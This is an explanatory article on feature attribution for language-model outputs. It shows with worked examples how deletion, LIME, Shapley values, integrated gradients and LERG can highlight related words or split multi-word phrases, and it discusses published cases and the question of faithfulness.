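# When feature attribution highlights related words and misses the phrase in explanations of generated text

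## How prompt words are scored for a generated text

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, the attribution score, for how much it contributed to that output. With a language model, the parts are usually the words of the user's prompt. Software tends to show the scores as a heat map, with the strongest colour on the highest-scoring words. Most of the methods began as tools for classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. Researchers later adapted them to models that write text, which have far more output to explain.

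Such a heat map can contain at least two kinds of error. A related-word error is a high score on a word that shares the topic of the right answer but isn't the word or phrase that matters. An incomplete-phrase error is an explanation that picks out only some of the words in a phrase. If a prompt mentions both suitcases and carry-on luggage, and the response depends on the carry-on luggage, a high score on "suitcases" would be a related-word error, and a high score on "carry" alone would be an incomplete-phrase error. Whether either result is actually a mistake depends on what the scores measure.

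### One prediction per token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens; a token is a word or a piece of one. The model produces its response one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = y_1 y_2 \dots y_N$, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

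Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses a short example. The prompt is *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and the response is "Le chien est noir." When the model generates "noir", its input is the prompt plus the generated prefix, which is the response so far ("Le chien est").

Each token in the response is a separate prediction to explain, so the explanation is a table. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a matrix with one row for each prompt token and one column for each response token. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the contribution of prompt token $i$ to response token $j$. If the model translates properly, the entry in the row for "black" and the column for "noir" should be high. The response doesn't have to come from the model, because the product above gives a probability to any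 text. Tuan and colleagues scored replies that people had written.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, print one of these tables for a trick question about the French president in 1250. The model replied that there was no president in France in 1250. The columns for "There was no" have their high scores in the rows for "Who" and "president", while those for "president in France" have theirs in the rows for "France" and "1250". Averaging along a row gives a single score for that prompt word, but Wu and colleagues advise normalising the columns first, because response words such as "the" and "is" often have much larger scores than nouns and verbs and would dominate the average.

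The generated prefix complicates the table because its tokens are also inputs and can receive part of the score. Nguyen measured that part on 120 factual questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available model. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score (counting negative scores by their absolute value), and the question received 25%. Anyone who reads such a map as a description of the prompt will misread it. The examples below instead keep the prefix in the input but score only the prompt.

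### Four ways to fill the table

For the "noir" column, suppose only "dog" and "black" vary while every other word stays in place. The model's probabilities for "noir", which are invented here, are 0.90 with both words, 0.80 without "dog", 0.10 without "black" and 0.04 without either. The score for "dog" should be small because the prefix already contains "chien".

The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls. Toolkits also list it as occlusion or leave-one-out.

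$$a_{ij} = p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - p(y_j \mid x_{\setminus i}, y_{<j})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without word $i$ and $y_{<j}$ is the prefix. "Black" scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and "dog" scores 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. We run the model once on the intact prompt and once with each prompt word removed, and each run fills a whole row of the table.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers, removes several words at once. It draws many perturbations, that is, changed copies of the prompt, and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a linear model to the results:

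$$\min_{w_0,\,w} \; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f_j(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

In this formula $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, $f_j(z)$ is the probability of token $y_j$ for that copy, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the word's score. With weights of 1 for the intact prompt, ½ for each copy missing one word and ¼ for the copy missing both, the fit gives "black" a score of 0.79 and "dog" 0.09. According to Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, LIME draws thousands of copies by default, whatever the length of the prompt. Their variant uses a small multiple of the number of units, for example ten copies per unit. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the original input, there may be no faithful linear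 explanation.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. A word's score is its average contribution over all subsets $S$ of the other words:

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_j(S \cup \{i\}) - f_j(S)\big]$$

$X$ is the set of all $M$ words, and the fraction in front makes the score equal to the average of what word $i$ adds over every possible order of adding the words. "Black" adds 0.76 when it comes first and 0.80 when "dog" is already there, so it scores 0.78. "Dog" adds 0.06 when it comes first and 0.10 after "black", so it scores 0.08. The two scores sum to 0.86, the difference between having both words present and having neither, whereas the deletion scores sum to 0.90. Computing the averaged scores exactly takes $2^M$ runs, which is more than a billion for a prompt of thirty words,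 so in practice people estimate them by sampling.

Integrated gradients doesn't remove words at all. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and one can scale those numbers smoothly from zero up to their real values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the input, along that whole path:

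$$a_{ij} = (e_i - e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f_j\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The real embeddings are $e$, the baseline (usually all zeros) is $e'$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The gradient at the real input isn't enough on its own, because if the model already gives "noir" a probability of 1, a small change to "black" has no effect, and a decisive word would score zero. Suppose the probability of "noir" is $0.04 + 0.76b + 0.06d + 0.04bd$, where $b$ and $d$ rise together from 0 to 1 as "black" and "dog" fade in. This formula matches the four invented figures when $b$ and $d$ are each 0 or 1. The scores are then 0.78 for "black" and 0.08 for "dog", the same as the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calculations at 20 to 300, and for generated text Wu and colleagues multiply that by the length of the response.

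| Method | "black" | "dog" | Work for the full seven-word prompt | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word deletion | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 runs | outputs |
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.09 | 70 runs at ten per word; thousands by default | outputs |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.78 | 0.08 | 128 runs | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 0.08 | 20–300 gradient steps per response token | internals |

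The Shapley value and integrated gradients agree closely here because the example uses easy numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where they differ, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs that rise from zero to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the input that ends at 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. They call a preference for either method somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients scores, like Shapley values, are guaranteed to sum to the change in the output, but for integrated gradients the guarantee assumes a smooth function. OLMoE may violate that assumption because it sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and can switch between them along the integration path. On that model, Nguyen found a median gap of 47% between the sum of the scores and the real change, even after 200 steps.

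All four methods also require deciding what counts as a word's absence. "Black" can be replaced with a gap, a mask marker, a zero embedding or the word "white", and each choice measures something different. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, which authors should report along with the heat map.

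### Open and closed models

Integrated gradients needs the model's internals, so it works only on a model you can run yourself. Deletion, LIME and the Shapley value need only the model's outputs. The formulas above use probabilities, which many commercial services don't disclose, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to do without them. They have the model answer each changed prompt and measure how similar the new text is to the original response, for instance by comparing embeddings. This measure compares whole texts, so the table has only one column. Wu and colleagues instead computed gradient scores on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, as a substitute for ChatGPT. The substitute was useful for their aim of detecting false statements, but its scores describe Vicuna's computation, not ChatGPT's.

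Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) list Captum, Inseq and SHAP as libraries that handle generated text, and their own library, *Interpreto*, offers ten methods, including the four described here. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that runs Inseq's versions of deletion, integrated gradients and plain gradients and shows the results in an interactive heat map. Newer methods such as ContextCite, CAGE and HETA are designed specifically for generated text.

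### Words, tokens and phrases

Someone has to choose the units that make up the rows. A multi-word expression is several words that act as one unit of meaning. A "hot dog" is a sausage in a bun, but a translator could not work that out by looking up "hot" and "dog" separately. "Carry-on luggage" is a milder case because it is a kind of luggage, but a reader couldn't tell from "carry" alone that it refers to an aircraft cabin.

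The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, follows a fixed vocabulary and splitting rules that take no account of such units. The rule that OpenAI published with GPT-2 in 2019 first separates letters from punctuation, so "carry-on luggage" makes at least four tokens: "carry", the hyphen, "on" and "luggage". Other tokenizers can keep the hyphen with the letters after it. An example that Poché and colleagues ran on the model Qwen3-0.6B shows "open-source" split into "open" and "-source", and the same treatment would cut "carry-on luggage" into three pieces. A tokenizer also splits any piece that is not in its vocabulary into smaller ones. The phrase may therefore take up three or more rows of the table, with no single row for the whole phrase.

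Some methods merge rows into larger units. Interpreto scores whole words by default, because word fragments are hard to read, but this still scores "luggage" on its own. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a grammatical parser to group words into phrases. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *CafGa* that scoring single words misses meaning that spans several of them, so they let users draw the boundaries by hand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes another approach, which keeps the small units and adds scores for pairs or groups of them.

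### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

A poor translation model might have seen "Le chien est noir" so often in training that it writes "noir" after "Le chien est" whatever colour the prompt mentions. If the prompt contains "black", a heat map that highlights that word would look plausible to anyone who knows a little French, but it would be unfaithful, because changing "black" to "white" wouldn't change the output. A faithful map would put all the weight on the generated prefix and none on the prompt, even though this would make the tool look broken. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) draws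 the same distinction for language models' explanations of their own answers, which can be fluent and logical without matching the computation behind them.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and need no explanation. They would also keep correct answers supplied by people out of these tests, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. They think complete faithfulness is unattainable and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. They point out that heat maps rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes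 independently of the others, though they don't endorse it. This assumption is clearly doubtful for multi-word expressions.

When the map highlights "suitcases" but not "carry-on luggage", the model may have used the phrase and the map missed it, or the map may be accurate and the model relied on the looser association. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of them from artefacts of the altered inputs.

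## Published cases of the error

The carry-on luggage example comes from a brief error analysis by Tuan and colleagues, who wanted to know which parts of a prompt influence which parts of a reply. They chose conversation because a reply often has no word-for-word counterpart in the prompt. In a translation, "noir" corresponds to "black", but when someone asks "How are you today?" and the answer is "Good. Thank you for asking.", the word "Good" answers "How are you" even though the two wouldn't be paired in a dictionary.

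Tuan and colleagues fine-tuned two models, meaning that they continued the models' training, on human-written conversations about daily life from *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017). TensorFlow's *daily dialog* page lists 11,118 conversations for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. One model was a version of GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, and the other was DialoGPT, which its developers had already trained on conversation. Both are several generations old.

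### How LERG scores a reply

Tuan and colleagues' method, LERG (local explanation of response generation), fills the same kind of table as deletion, LIME and the Shapley value, and needs only the model's outputs. It compares response tokens by the relative change in their probabilities, and it comes in two variants. With raw probabilities, the tokens that started with the highest probabilities tend to dominate the table. For example, if a deletion cuts one token's probability from 0.90 to 0.45 and another's from 0.02 to 0.001, the first falls far more in absolute terms, though the second becomes twenty times less likely.

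LERG_L is a linear fit in the manner of LIME, except that it divides each probability by the one for the intact prompt:

$$\min_{a_{1j},\dots,a_{Mj}} \; \sum_{\tilde{x}} \left( \frac{p(y_j \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<j})}{p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})} - \sum_i a_{ij} z_i \right)^2$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a perturbation of the prompt $x$, and $z_i$ is defined as in LIME. The denominator is the same for every perturbation, so dividing by it only rescales the scores for a single response token. In the "noir" example, it would raise the scores of both "black" and "dog" by a ninth without changing their order. Only comparisons between different response tokens change.

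LERG_S resembles the Shapley value. It adds word $i$ to each of $m$ sampled perturbations that lack it and averages the change in the logarithm of the probability:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{\tilde{x}} \Big[ \log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup \{x_i\}, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<j}) \Big]$$

Using the logarithm gives "dog" a larger share of the total score. With the same invented probabilities for "noir" as before, "black" scores 2.60 and "dog" scores 0.52, so "dog" has 17% of the total, against 9% under the ordinary Shapley value. Most of its score comes from the case where "black" is missing and "dog" raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.10. That increase is small in absolute terms, but the change in the logarithm depends on the ratio, which is 2.5. A word that makes an unlikely token slightly less unlikely can therefore get a sizeable score.

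For each explanation they drew 1,000 perturbed copies of the prompt, changing at most half of the tokens in each so that the copies would stay closer to ordinary text. A prompt of twenty tokens has more than 600,000 such copies, so 1,000 is a small sample. They ran each method three times and found a variance of at most 0.001. This seems to refer to their average test results, though, and it doesn't show whether the scores in one map would be the same on a second draw.

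### The carry-on luggage map

Tuan and colleagues print three example maps. One links the idiom "hot potato" in the response to "reduce the price of gasoline". Another links "thanks" to "would like", which they take as a sign that the model has detected politeness. The third, which they describe as a typical error, links "carry" to "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage". They say a complete explanation should have clustered "carry-on luggage" together. "Hot potato" is also a multi-word expression, so by their account the method doesn't miss every phrase.

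The prompt runs along the horizontal axis of these maps and the response along the vertical one. The description of the third map doesn't say which of the four words are on which axis, and the meaning of the links depends on this. If "carry" is in the response and the others are in the prompt, then three baggage words each helped to make "carry" more likely. In that case LERG_L would rank the three exactly as a LIME fit to the same perturbations would, so its division by the original probability couldn't have caused the error. If "carry" is in the prompt, then one word made three response words more likely. Reading the map would then involve comparing response tokens with one another, and the division does affect that comparison.

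The map contains both kinds of error. The links to "bags" and "suitcases" are related-word errors. "Luggage" does belong to the phrase, but the map links it to "carry" as a separate word and never shows "carry-on luggage" as a unit, which is an incomplete-phrase error. Giving the whole phrase a single row or column would fix only the incomplete-phrase error, and lowering the scores for "bags" and "suitcases" would fix only the related-word errors.

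These errors also affect readers differently. A reader who sees "suitcases" highlighted still learns that the exchange is about baggage, but not that it is about carry-on bags. An incomplete phrase can be harmless ("luggage" for "carry-on luggage") or reverse the meaning, as in one of the later cases.

The authors call the example "typical" but give no count. If they had made 1,000 maps, they would have had about ten such examples to choose from at an error rate of 1%, and about five hundred at a rate of 50%. The printed example could look the same in either case. It is good evidence that a working method can produce such maps on real dialogue, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To measure the rate, someone would have to mark the important phrases in a sample of conversations beforehand and then count the maps that miss them.

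### A reply that a person wrote

A person, not the chatbot, wrote the reply in the carry-on luggage map, so the map doesn't show why a chatbot wrote what it did. Tuan and colleagues took the reply from the dataset and measured how changes to the prompt affected the probability that the model gave to the words in that reply. They used human replies because chatbots usually draw their replies partly at random, so any one reply is only a sample, and because an early mistake affects the tokens after it. Their code package, *LERG*, takes the response as an input alongside the prompt, so a user could also supply a reply that the model had generated.

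Many of the words in the human replies were probably not the models' first choice. The two fine-tuned models had test perplexities of 12.35 and 11.83. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token, so the models assigned tokens in the human replies an average probability of roughly 8%. The probabilities vary widely, because small grammatical words are easy to predict and content words are much harder.

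This affects how we should read the links to "carry". Suppose "carry" is in the response, and the model gave it a probability of 0.2% with "suitcases" in the prompt and 0.1% without. LERG_S would score that doubling the same as a rise from 40% to 80%. The high score for "suitcases" would correctly reflect the doubling, even though the model was almost certain not to write "carry" in either case.

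Here too, the generated prefix consists of the person's earlier words rather than generated text. If the whole phrase is in the response, the model's input already contains "carry-on" by the time it reaches "luggage", so the prompt adds little to the prediction of that word. The prompt's influence would show up mainly at "carry". A reader would then see one highlighted fragment and two pale ones, even though the method had measured everything correctly.

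The authors relied on their own understanding of the conversation to decide that "carry-on luggage" was the right answer. Any English speaker would probably agree with them, but this is a judgement of plausibility. The person who wrote the reply presumably had a cabin bag in mind, which isn't evidence of whether the model treated the words as a unit.

### The authors' two readings

Tuan and colleagues offer two explanations for the error and don't choose between them. One is that the model may never have connected the right words. In that case, they suggest, future work might use explanations to evaluate dialogue models, which researchers still disagree about how to measure. A model whose attribution maps repeatedly missed its phrases would presumably score lower.

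The fault may instead lie with the method, and here their advice is more cautious. They remind readers that explanation methods are only attempts to explain the model, and recommend analysing the maps carefully and using them as a reference without relying on them fully.

The first suggestion, marking a model down because of a bad map, works only if the map is faithful, and the second reading puts that in doubt. "Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation" reports no further test on the luggage dialogue that would settle the question. LERG_S did better than the other methods in the paper's removal tests and reader study, and replacing tokens with parsed phrases made little difference to the overall trend, but these results are averaged over many dialogues and can't show what went wrong in this one.

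Because a person wrote the reply, there is a third possibility, which the paper doesn't discuss. Perhaps neither the model nor the method failed, and the map is correct but doesn't show what the reply was about, which is what the reader wants to know. The scores measure which prompt words made each token easier to predict in a reply the model didn't write, and "suitcases" may be nearly as useful for that as "carry-on luggage".

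### Two later cases

Huang and Chan (2026) give a clearer example of the incomplete phrase, with much newer models, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They asked Llama and Mistral models to label film reviews, answering only "Positive" or "Negative". One negative review contains the phrase "very little positive". For each attribution method, they marked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention weights, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each earlier token. It marked the phrase. Huang and Chan write that the other methods tended to mark isolated tokens such as "positive", or nearby ones, and could miss the phrase that explains the answer.

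A reader who saw only "positive" highlighted would think the model had taken the review to mean the opposite of what it said, or had reached the right label by luck. This error is therefore more serious than missing the "on" in "carry-on". The complication in the dialogue study also doesn't apply here, because the task was to explain the model's own one-word answer.

Huang and Chan chose this example to illustrate the advantage of their method, and they don't report how often the other methods split such phrases. The 10% cut-off could also produce some of the effect. If "positive" scored just above it and "very little" just below, the map would show a broken phrase even though the scores were nearly equal. Raw attention weights, one of the methods compared, are never negative, so a high weight on "positive" doesn't show whether the word pushed the answer towards "Positive" or "Negative".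 "Positive" is also one of the two permitted answers. A model might respond strongly to the word for that reason alone, and a map that singled it out would then be accurate.

Grad-ELLM's success needs the same caution. Its map is more plausible than the others because it marks "very little positive", though the Grad-ELLM paper states that its study doesn't evaluate plausibility. The highlighting also doesn't show whether the model combined the three words to reach its answer. The paper includes a second negative review in which Grad-ELLM marks "nothing positive" and "terrible piece of film", which makes a fluke less likely but has the same limitation.

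Boyle and colleagues open their paper on CafGa with a sentence about a hard journey in which "the incredible view at the top made it worth it." They use it to illustrate how the words "made it worth it" carry meaning as a group. They report no model or scores for the sentence, so unlike the other two cases, it isn't an observed error.

It is still a useful example because no single word obviously stands for the whole phrase "made it worth it". A reader who sees "luggage" highlighted can guess "carry-on luggage", but here only "worth" has much meaning by itself, and it could just as easily appear in "not worth it". The other three words are among the most common in English. If a map gave each of the four a modest score, the reader would have to notice that they belong together, and "incredible" might well score higher than any of them.

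## What calculation shows about phrases and interchangeable words

We can't tell from the luggage map what is to blame, because nobody knows how the model used those words. With an invented model, we can write down the output for every version of a prompt, so we know in advance how the words matter and can calculate the scores each method would give. The outputs in the examples below are illustrative and don't come from a real language model.

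### All three words, or any one of them

Suppose three words in a prompt can each be present or absent while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. In case A, the words are "carry", "on" and "luggage", and the output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise, so they work as a phrase. In case B, the words are "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage", and the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. These words are interchangeable, as near-synonyms might be for a model whose output depends only on whether the topic is baggage.

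The Shapley value averages a word's effect on the output over every order in which the words can be added one at a time. The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last word is added in case A, and when the first word is added in case B. Each word comes last in a third of the orders and first in a third, so every word scores 1/3 in both cases.

A linear fit to all eight subsets, with equal weights, also gives the same word scores in both cases. A word's score is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. In case A, one of the four copies with "luggage" has an output of 1 and none of the four without it does, so the score is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4. In case B, all four copies with "luggage" and three of the four without it have an output of 1, so the score is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The two fits differ only in their constant term (−1/4 in A, 1/2 in B), which a heat map doesn't show.

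One can at least check how well the line fits. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the share of variance explained as their measure of faithfulness:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(f(S)-\hat f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

The real output is $f$, its average is $\bar f$ and the fitted output is $\hat f$. In both A and B, the squared errors sum to 1/2 and the total variation is 7/8, so $R^2$ is 3/7, or about 43%. An $R^2$ this low is a useful sign that separate word scores miss much of what the model does. But because it is the same in A and B, it can't be used to identify what the scores miss.

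One-word deletion does separate the cases. Removing any one word in A takes the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1. Removing any one word in B changes nothing, so each scores 0. But a word the model ignores also scores 0, so someone who saw the map for case B would conclude that baggage had nothing to do with the output.

LIME falls between these results. With the same halving weights as in the "noir" example, it gives scores of 4/9 in A and 1/9 in B. The cases now differ, but only in the size of the scores, and a reader would probably take the lower score in B to mean that the words matter less there.

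No list of word scores can show whether the words act together, replace one another or do neither. For any list, there is a model in which each word adds its own score to the output, whatever the other words are. Whether the method is deletion, LIME, the Shapley value or integrated gradients, it would give that model the same list as the model being explained.

### Scores for pairs of words

An interaction score measures what two words do together beyond the sum of what they do separately. The Shapley interaction index for words $i$ and $j$ is

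$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq X\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\big[f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)\big]$$

$X$ is again the set of all $M$ words, and $T$ is a subset of the words other than $i$ and $j$. The bracket is zero if adding $j$ has the same effect whether or not $i$ is present. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains the fraction in front by treating $i$ and $j$ as a single player. The index is then the average of the bracket over all orders of the players, where $T$ is the set of words that come before the pair. The index predates its use on language models. According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), it began as a measure for pairs, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups in 1997.

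With three words, $T$ is either empty or contains the one remaining word, each with a weight of 1/2. In case A, the bracket is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 without the third word and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 with it, so the index is +1/2. In case B, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 without the third word and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 with it, so the index is −1/2. A positive index means that each word makes the other more useful, and a negative index means that they overlap.

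*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) warns against reading these numbers as shares of the output, since the single-word scores are the Shapley values and already account for the total. Extending the index to all three words gives +1 in both cases, so a larger group doesn't necessarily make the distinction clearer. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the index can exaggerate interactions or give them signs that look wrong. Their Shapley–Taylor index makes the scores for words and pairs sum to the change in the output. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the Shapley–Taylor index puts too much of the total on the largest groups it scores. They instead fit a weighted model with one term for each word and one for each pair.

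| Score | Case A: all three needed | Case B: any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each word | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Equal-weight linear fit, each word | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| LIME with halving weights, each word | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| One-word deletion, each word | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index, each pair | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, each word and each pair | 0 and +1/3 | 1 and −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap, each word and each pair | −1/6 and +1/2 | 5/6 and −1/2 |

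All three pair scores have the right sign here, but a positive score doesn't prove that two words form a phrase. In the translation prompt, the model may write "noir" only when both "French" and "black" are present. Those two words would then have a positive interaction, although they aren't a phrase.

The sign of an interaction can also depend on whether the output is measured in probabilities or their logarithms. With the invented probabilities for "noir", the interaction between "black" and "dog" is 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.10 + 0.04 = +0.04. With logarithms of the same four numbers it is −0.80, because "dog" multiplies the probability by 2.5 when "black" is missing and by only 1.125 when it is present. The same model would look slightly phrase-like on the first scale and clearly redundant on the second. LERG_S uses logarithms and many other tools use probabilities, so two interaction maps could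 disagree even if both are correct.

Pair scores also take more computation and are harder to read. A prompt of thirty words has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, although algorithms such as SPEX can search much longer inputs without checking every group.

### How "suitcase" outranks "carry-on"

Real prompts can contain both a phrase and a related word. Suppose "carry-on" adds 0.2 to the output, "luggage" and "suitcase" add 0.6 each, and "carry-on" and "luggage" together add a further 0.6. The total is 2.0, so the output here is a raw model score, not a probability.

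The Shapley value splits the joint 0.6 equally between the two words that produce it. "Carry-on" gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, "luggage" gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and "suitcase" stays at 0.6. An explanation that highlights the top two words will show "luggage" and "suitcase". That is both a related-word error and an incomplete-phrase error, even though "carry-on luggage" contributes more (1.4) than "suitcase" (0.6).

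The calculation correctly shows that "suitcase" adds more than "carry-on" on average across orderings of the words. The problem is ranking the words separately when part of the phrase's score comes from its two words together. With these contributions, "carry-on" would rank above "suitcase" only if the joint effect exceeded 0.8. One-word deletion ranks the words differently, with 1.2 for "luggage", 0.8 for "carry-on" and 0.6 for "suitcase", because it credits the whole joint effect to each of the two words in the phrase.

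Under the Shapley value, tokens in longer phrases score lower. If "carry-on luggage" takes up four tokens and adds 1.0 only when all four are present, each token scores 0.25. A separate one-token word that adds 0.3 will outrank all four, even though the phrase contributes more than three times as much. In an equal-weight linear fit, the four tokens get only 0.125 each. A phrase can therefore rank lower just because the tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

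The imbalance is greater if the phrase and the related word can replace each other. Suppose the output is 1 if the prompt contains either "suitcase" or both "carry-on" and "luggage". The Shapley value of "suitcase" is 2/3, since adding it changes the output unless both other words were added first. "Carry-on" and "luggage" get 1/6 each. The phrase produces the output as well as "suitcase" does, but each of its words gets a quarter of the score for "suitcase". If we merge the phrase into a single unit before calculating, it and "suitcase" get 1/2 each.

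Merging helps only when someone knows or correctly guesses which words form a phrase. Merging "luggage" and "suitcase" by mistake would hide the phrase again.

### When a limit on deletion hides the answer

Methods that limit how much of the prompt they remove can give interchangeable words a score of zero even when the output depends on them.

In one four-word prompt, any one of three words is enough for an output of 1, and the fourth has no effect. If each copy of the prompt may lose at most two words, there are eleven possible copies, including the intact prompt. Every copy keeps at least one of the three interchangeable words, so the output is always 1. A linear fit therefore sets its constant to 1 and every word score to zero. Averaging the effect of adding a word, as LERG_S does, also gives every word a score of zero.

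The printed formula for LERG_L has no constant, so the word scores have to add up to about 1 in every copy. Fitting it to the same eleven copies gives all four words a score of 0.37, so the word that has no effect looks as important as the others.

The limit has the opposite effect on a phrase. If the output needs all three words, fitting the eleven copies, this time with a constant, gives each word a score of 0.49, compared with 0.25 when the fit uses every possible copy. The fourth word gets 0.15, although it still has no effect on the output. This happens because the limit makes the deletions depend on one another. A copy missing the fourth word can be missing only one other word, and the linear fit turns some of that dependence into a score for the fourth word.

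The effect is weaker in a longer prompt. Tuan and colleagues changed at most half of the tokens in each copy, so three interchangeable words in a twenty-token prompt can all disappear. If every permitted copy is equally likely, all three are missing from about 6.7% of copies, compared with 12.5% without the limit. The model's dependence on the words is then harder to detect, but it becomes undetectable only if the interchangeable words outnumber the tokens that can be changed. This is more likely in short messages or in prompts that keep repeating the topic.

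### Prompts that nobody would write

The limit is useful because a model's outputs for prompts with many missing words may be a poor guide to how it handles normal sentences. Researchers call such prompts off-manifold, meaning they lie outside the range of realistic data.

The Shapley value depends heavily on such fragments. It gives the same total weight to each possible number of other words present, so in a twenty-token prompt, the effect of adding a word to an empty prompt counts as much as the effect of adding it to the other nineteen. One strange output can therefore change the ranking. If the output in case A is 0.6 when "on" appears alone and everything else stays the same, "on" scores 0.53, while "carry" and "luggage" fall to 0.23 each. The output still requires the whole phrase on any prompt a person might type, but the map gives the highest score to the phrase's least informative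 word.

People disagree about whether this is an error. The scores describe how the model really behaves on the fragments, so they are useful for studying its response to damaged text, but probably not for explaining why it answered an ordinary question.

One reply is to have a second language model replace "carry-on" with words that fit the sentence, such as "hand" or "checked", instead of leaving a gap. This keeps the text natural, but the score then depends on which words the second model tends to choose. Suppose the output stays at 1 with "hand luggage" and drops to 0 with "checked luggage". If the second model picks each half of the time, "carry-on" scores 0.5. If it picks "hand" nine times in ten, the score is 0.1. The model under study hasn't changed, and the score is lower only because the replacement more often means the same thing as "carry-on".

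Another option is the conditional Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey contrast it with the marginal version, which fills in missing features without regard to the ones that remain. The conditional version averages over realistic inputs that share the remaining features. This keeps it close to real data but requires estimating which inputs are realistic. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

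When words are related, the conditional version can credit a word the model ignores, an error it might seem to prevent. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the prompt contains "luggage" and 0 otherwise, ignoring "suitcase", and the two words always appear together in the data, in half of all prompts. Knowing that "suitcase" is present then raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because "luggage" must be present too. For a prompt containing both words, the conditional Shapley value gives each word 0.25, while the marginal version gives "luggage" 0.5 and "suitcase" 0.

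The 0.25 for "suitcase" correctly measures how much the word helps us predict the output, but it is misleading about which word the model uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that conditional scores can be large for completely irrelevant features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also questions whether switching versions would stabilise rankings. It argues that neither marginal nor conditional scores give a stable order when two correlated features play symmetrical roles. In its simulation, two equally important features swapped order about half the time under both settings tested. The paper acknowledges that the software's second setting only approximates the conditional method, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the argument.

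### What the impossibility theorem proves

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2024, is about whether one can tell from a feature's score what happens to the output when that feature changes a little. This is a simpler question than whether a model uses a phrase.

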